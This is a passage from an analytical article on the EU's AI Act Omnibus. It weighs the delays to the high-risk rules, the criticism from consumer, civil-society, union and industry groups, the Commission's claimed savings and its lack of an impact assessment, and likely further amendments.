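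The European Commission (2026) agrees that such systems need strict rules. In a reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, it wrote that recruitment AI should count as high-risk, even when a company uses it only within its own group, because it can materially affect people's rights and opportunities. In the same reply, it welcomed the deal that postponed the rules.

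Discrimination law and the GDPR already apply to these systems, so a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can complain or sue now. But the applicant may have little evidence, because the company doesn't yet have to produce the logs, documentation and bias tests that the high-risk rules require.

BEUC's summary is less accurate on products. BEUC says the safety requirements for AI in medical devices and toys have been postponed until August 2028, but both must already meet safety requirements under product-specific laws. Only the AI Act's additional requirements have been postponed, and these were originally due to apply in August 2027, not August 2026 as BEUC's text suggests.

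Some people will wait much longer than 16 months. Suppose that in January 2027 a police force starts using a new program to assess the reliability of evidence. Under the original Act, the program would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first day. The grandfathering clause now exempts it until August 2030, more than three and a half years later, unless its design changes significantly.

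However, the original date of August 2026 would have protected people less than the critics imply, because the rules would have gone largely unenforced in countries with no working authority. People lose the most protection from the delay in countries that were ready to enforce the rules.

In its proposal, the European Commission said it didn't expect the changes to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they didn't change the requirements or the range of regulated systems. The Commission overlooked the timing, since someone rejected in 2026 can't use a right to an explanation that starts in December 2027. Its statement also doesn't match the final law, which moved machinery out of the Act's direct rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component.

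People will go without these safeguards for longer. It is uncertain how many will be harmed as a result, and neither BEUC nor EDRi offers an estimate.

### Are the changes only cosmetic?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the law from another direction in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the AI Act regulates too much and that the Omnibus missed the chance to repair it. The changes are "more cosmetic than real", in Raposo's view, because the Act's main problems concern its design rather than its dates. The essay gives several examples:

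- The standards are meant to work across sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless for another.
- The Omnibus lets a single notified body check a product under both the AI Act and the sector's own law, but few bodies are qualified to do both.
- Only a handful of developers can tell with confidence whether a general-purpose model has crossed the computing threshold for systemic risk.
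- Companies that join a regulatory sandbox accept close scrutiny but get no tax relief or similar reward.
- It is unclear how the Act's rules on reusing personal data in a sandbox fit with the GDPR's own test for using data for a new purpose.

The point about notified bodies is convincing, because a simpler application doesn't increase the number of experts. The last point could matter to a company that wants to develop a diagnostic tool from records that hospitals collected to treat patients. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Most developers are so far below it that they don't need a precise calculation, and those near it usually know roughly how much computing power they used. The calculation is mainly difficult for a company that modifies someone else's model and doesn't know how the original developer trained it.

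Raposo warns that a provider without a standard in 2026 may still lack one when the new deadline arrives. That risk remains, because only one harmonised standard has become available since Raposo's essay appeared.

The "cosmetic" criticism fits the high-risk requirements, which the Omnibus hardly changed, but not the whole law. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of ChatGPT and Grok, and it allows many hiring tools to avoid the high-risk rules permanently. Raposo also praises the ban on AI-made intimate imagery for closing a real gap. In its release on the final vote, the European Parliament presents the limited change to the requirements as a strength, saying the law helps companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

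### An industry with different interests

On the day of the deal, the trade press described it as a win for companies (Newman, *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business*, 2026). Many companies disagreed. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of business software, counted only two true simplifications, the delay and the exemption for machinery, in *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026). The law firm Noerr also concluded in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the deal falls short of its aim of promoting innovation.

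The BSA's count leaves out the relief for smaller companies, which is of little use to large software firms. CCIA Europe's main example of a missed simplification is the duty to register systems that their providers consider harmless. EDRi considered the proposal to abolish this duty one of the most dangerous in the package. EDRi has the better argument, since registration costs very little and makes it possible to check providers' judgement.

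Manufacturers were happier with the deal, which DigitalEurope called "a major win" because it moved machinery to the sector's own law. The association said manufacturers would no longer face a double conformity assessment, saving a typical SME up to €600,000 in the first year. But the original Act never required a separate second assessment, and €600,000 is a maximum, so it is a poor estimate of what a typical SME would save. DigitalEurope based the figure on a March 2025 report on AI standards from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Manufacturers will face much of the cost again when the Commission writes equivalent requirements into machinery law.

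DigitalEurope also cites a projection that the AI Act would reduce investment in AI by nearly 20%. The projection comes from a July 2021 report, published three months after the Commission's first draft of the Act, so it can't have measured the effect of the law as adopted.

The trade union confederation ETUC restated its opposition to the same change the day after the deal. The Estonian union body EAKL reposted ETUC's statement as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026).

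Makers of medical devices still have to follow both the AI Act and medical device law. DigitalEurope, which says that 95% of these makers are SMEs and scale-ups, regrets this, while BEUC considers it good news for consumers.

The main gain for start-ups and growing technology firms is the lighter treatment of small mid-cap companies. Markeviciute (2026), in the EU Tech Loop opinion piece *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, expects this to give scale-ups practical support. EDRi objects that a company with hundreds of employees can build surveillance tools, and that company size is a poor guide to an AI system's risk. Both sides overstate the importance of this relief, which saves companies little and leaves the safety requirements unchanged.

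| Group | What it gained | What it still objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology and software companies | More time for high-risk systems | Registration of systems judged harmless, short notice for marking and labelling |
| Machine makers | AI requirements in their own sector's law | Not yet clear, because the Commission hasn't set the new requirements |
| Medical device makers | A later start, and possible limits on overlapping duties | Two laws for the same product |
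| Start-ups and scale-ups | Simpler paperwork for some, lower maximum fines for small mid-caps | Too little help with complex rules |

### What the Commission expected to save

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The table breaks this total down using the Commission's estimates for individual measures. The figure for "other measures" is the total minus the measures listed separately.

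| Measure in the proposal | Estimated saving per year | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for standards before starting the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million | Fixed dates instead |
| Lift the AI literacy duty from companies | Up to €222.75 million | Duty softened, not lifted |
| Shorter documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| No registration of systems judged harmless | Up to €0.15 million | Duty kept, with a shorter entry |
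| Other measures | About €3.8 million | Various |

Two measures therefore account for about 98% of the total, and both estimates are uncertain. The literacy figure depends on a guess about the cost per company. If companies saved nothing on literacy or registration, the total would be about €74 million to €210 million, based on the Commission's figures.

The Commission reasoned that compliance is cheaper with a standard than without one, so the savings from the delay depend on the standards being ready in time. If the standards are late again, companies will only have postponed much of the expense.

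The estimate is also one-sided because it includes what companies save on paperwork but not what job applicants lose when a biased hiring tool goes untested for longer. That loss would be hard to express in euros, but leaving it out makes the delay seem to have no downside.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package of digital measures, including the changes to data law, so it is of little use for judging the Omnibus.

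### Does the Omnibus reward lobbying?

EDRi's wider concern is the precedent the Omnibus sets. It argues that if powerful companies can get a law reopened before it applies, its implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". EDRi says industry first presents a safeguard as a burden, then asks for targeted simplification, and finally pushes for delays, less transparency and exceptions for particular sectors.

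Industry statements support part of this account. DigitalEurope led a letter from more than 50 associations that called for moving machinery, among other changes. After the deal, DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said, "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry." She gave the score as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", referring to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

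Lobbying alone doesn't explain the law. Technology companies failed to remove the registration duty or win 12 more months for marking and labelling, and medical device makers stayed under both laws. The standards and many of the authorities were missing, which was a reason for the delay regardless of lobbying. EDRi's account fits machinery best, since the Omnibus never properly explains why that sector deserved different treatment.

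BEUC fears that the Commission's new power to limit AI Act duties for products such as toys and medical devices could lead to further deregulation. The power has limits, but it is not yet clear how strictly the Commission will judge whether a sector's own law protects people equally well.

The prediction that concessions would lead to new demands has already come true. On the day of the deal, the BSA said the EU "needs to do more and better", and DigitalEurope committed to working on further simplification. Neither group asked in its statement for another postponement of the high-risk rules, so the warning that a second delay will follow is still a prediction.

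### A hurried law without an impact assessment

The Commission normally compares several policy options in an impact assessment before it proposes an important law. It didn't do one for the Omnibus, saying the changes were technical. EDRi calls the evidence weak and says the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry.

The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn and 106 from a panel of small companies. But the spring consultations were about a strategy for AI adoption, a cybersecurity law and a data strategy, with questions on simplification attached. The autumn call covered the whole digital package, lasted four weeks and closed only five weeks before the Commission published its proposal. The Commission says it otherwise relied mainly on its own internal analysis.

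EDRi also criticises the Commission for not making proper use of the Advisory Forum, which the AI Act created so that companies, researchers and civil society could advise on the law. Uuk reports that the Forum met for only the second time on 16 November 2026, when it adopted its rules of procedure. It could therefore hardly have advised on a proposal published a year earlier, but this is a poor excuse for the Commission, which appoints the Forum's members.

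Scholars had similar doubts about the method before the deal. An article published by Jean-Monnet-Saar, a website on European law, criticises the "piecemeal approach" of collecting stakeholders' complaints in workshops and turning them into separate amendments. It adds that the results are hard to understand even for people who have studied the field for years. The amendments were technical in that sense, but their effects were not necessarily minor.

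In November 2025 the trade union confederation ETUC's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* said the European Ombudsman had ruled that the Commission's current approach amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman's inquiry concerned earlier proposals, so it supports the unions' complaint about the Commission's habits but doesn't establish a fault in the Omnibus.

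Some companies, by contrast, complain that the EU's simplification drive as a whole is too slow. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope told Politico that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. This complaint hardly applies to the Omnibus, which passed quickly.

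The text shows signs of haste, such as cross-references to provisions that don't cover the relevant matter. Another month of legal checking might have caught such mistakes. An impact assessment wouldn't have, but it could have compared a delay of 16 months with one of six or twelve, and estimated how many systems the grandfathering clause would exempt. Parliament and the Council had to decide without that information.

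The procedural argument is hardest to defend for the ban on intimate imagery, because EDRi itself accepts that the harm is severe. EDRi still objects that lawmakers bypassed Article 112 of the AI Act, under which the Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year. It fears that a hurried ban could lead companies to block lawful adult content and information on sexual health, and that it could hinder security research. The concern about security research is justified, because the ban has no exception for testers.

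But Article 112 doesn't prevent Parliament and the Council from adding a ban on their own initiative. A proposal after the annual review would have had to go through the same legislative procedure, leaving nudifiers legal under the AI Act for longer. Parliament's negotiator Michael McNamara called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate. In Parliament's announcement of the deal, he said it gives the EU "the tools to act" when providers ignore threats to human dignity. BEUC, though critical of the rushed process, called the ban "long overdue". Speed was defensible for the ban, but less so for the permanent changes to machinery law, which didn't respond to a comparable emergency.

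### Plans to change the AI Act again

The Commission started its next review of EU digital law, the Digital Fitness Check, on the day it proposed the Omnibus. The review examines the combined effect of these laws on competitiveness. The Commission says the review will also help it find where "further adjustments will need to be proposed" in the second half of its 2024 to 2029 term. This wording suggests that the Commission already expected to propose more changes before it had done the analysis, though it doesn't commit the Commission to amending the AI Act in particular.

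The Commission planned to adopt the Fitness Check in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. That is also about the latest the Commission could propose a second delay of the Annex III rules. If the remaining standards are still far from ready, the Fitness Check would be a convenient occasion to propose one. The BSA already wants the EU to use the Fitness Check to make its digital rules clearer and more proportionate.

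The AI Act could change again for medical devices. The Omnibus left the Act's overlap with medical device law in place, but DigitalEurope points out that the Commission proposed removing it in December 2025. The Commission is also preparing an industrial AI strategy. Uuk reports that the Commission's special envoy for the subject, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented the forthcoming blueprint to member states on 18 November 2026. The account of that meeting describes a plan for spreading AI in industry and doesn't mention amending the Act.

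Other groups want stricter rules. EDRi wants lawmakers to extend the list of prohibited practices to cover, for example, emotion recognition in policing and migration, and the export of systems that companies may not sell in the EU. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the ETUC calls for a separate law, the planned Quality Jobs Act, to regulate AI at work and give workers the right to challenge and overturn automated decisions. That law could protect the supermarket's staff even if their employer's hiring tool is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules.

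The Commission plans a full evaluation of the AI Act for 2029. Several of the main arguments about the Omnibus will remain predictions until then, or at least until the new deadlines pass.

| Prediction | Who makes it | When the evidence should arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will rush high-risk systems to market to avoid the rules | EDRi and ECNL, one of the co-signatories of its paper | By December 2027, but exempt systems need no registration, so nobody may be able to count them |
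| Standards will still be missing when the rules start | Raposo | December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| The Commission will use delegated acts to weaken protection | BEUC | August 2027, the deadline for those acts |
| Lawmakers will reopen the Act again under pressure from industry | EDRi | From early 2027, after the Fitness Check |
| Workers will get weaker protection from AI in machines | Ståhl and Romani | August 2028, when the new machinery requirements must apply |
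| Companies will save money without any loss of protection | European Commission | The evaluation in 2029 at the earliest |
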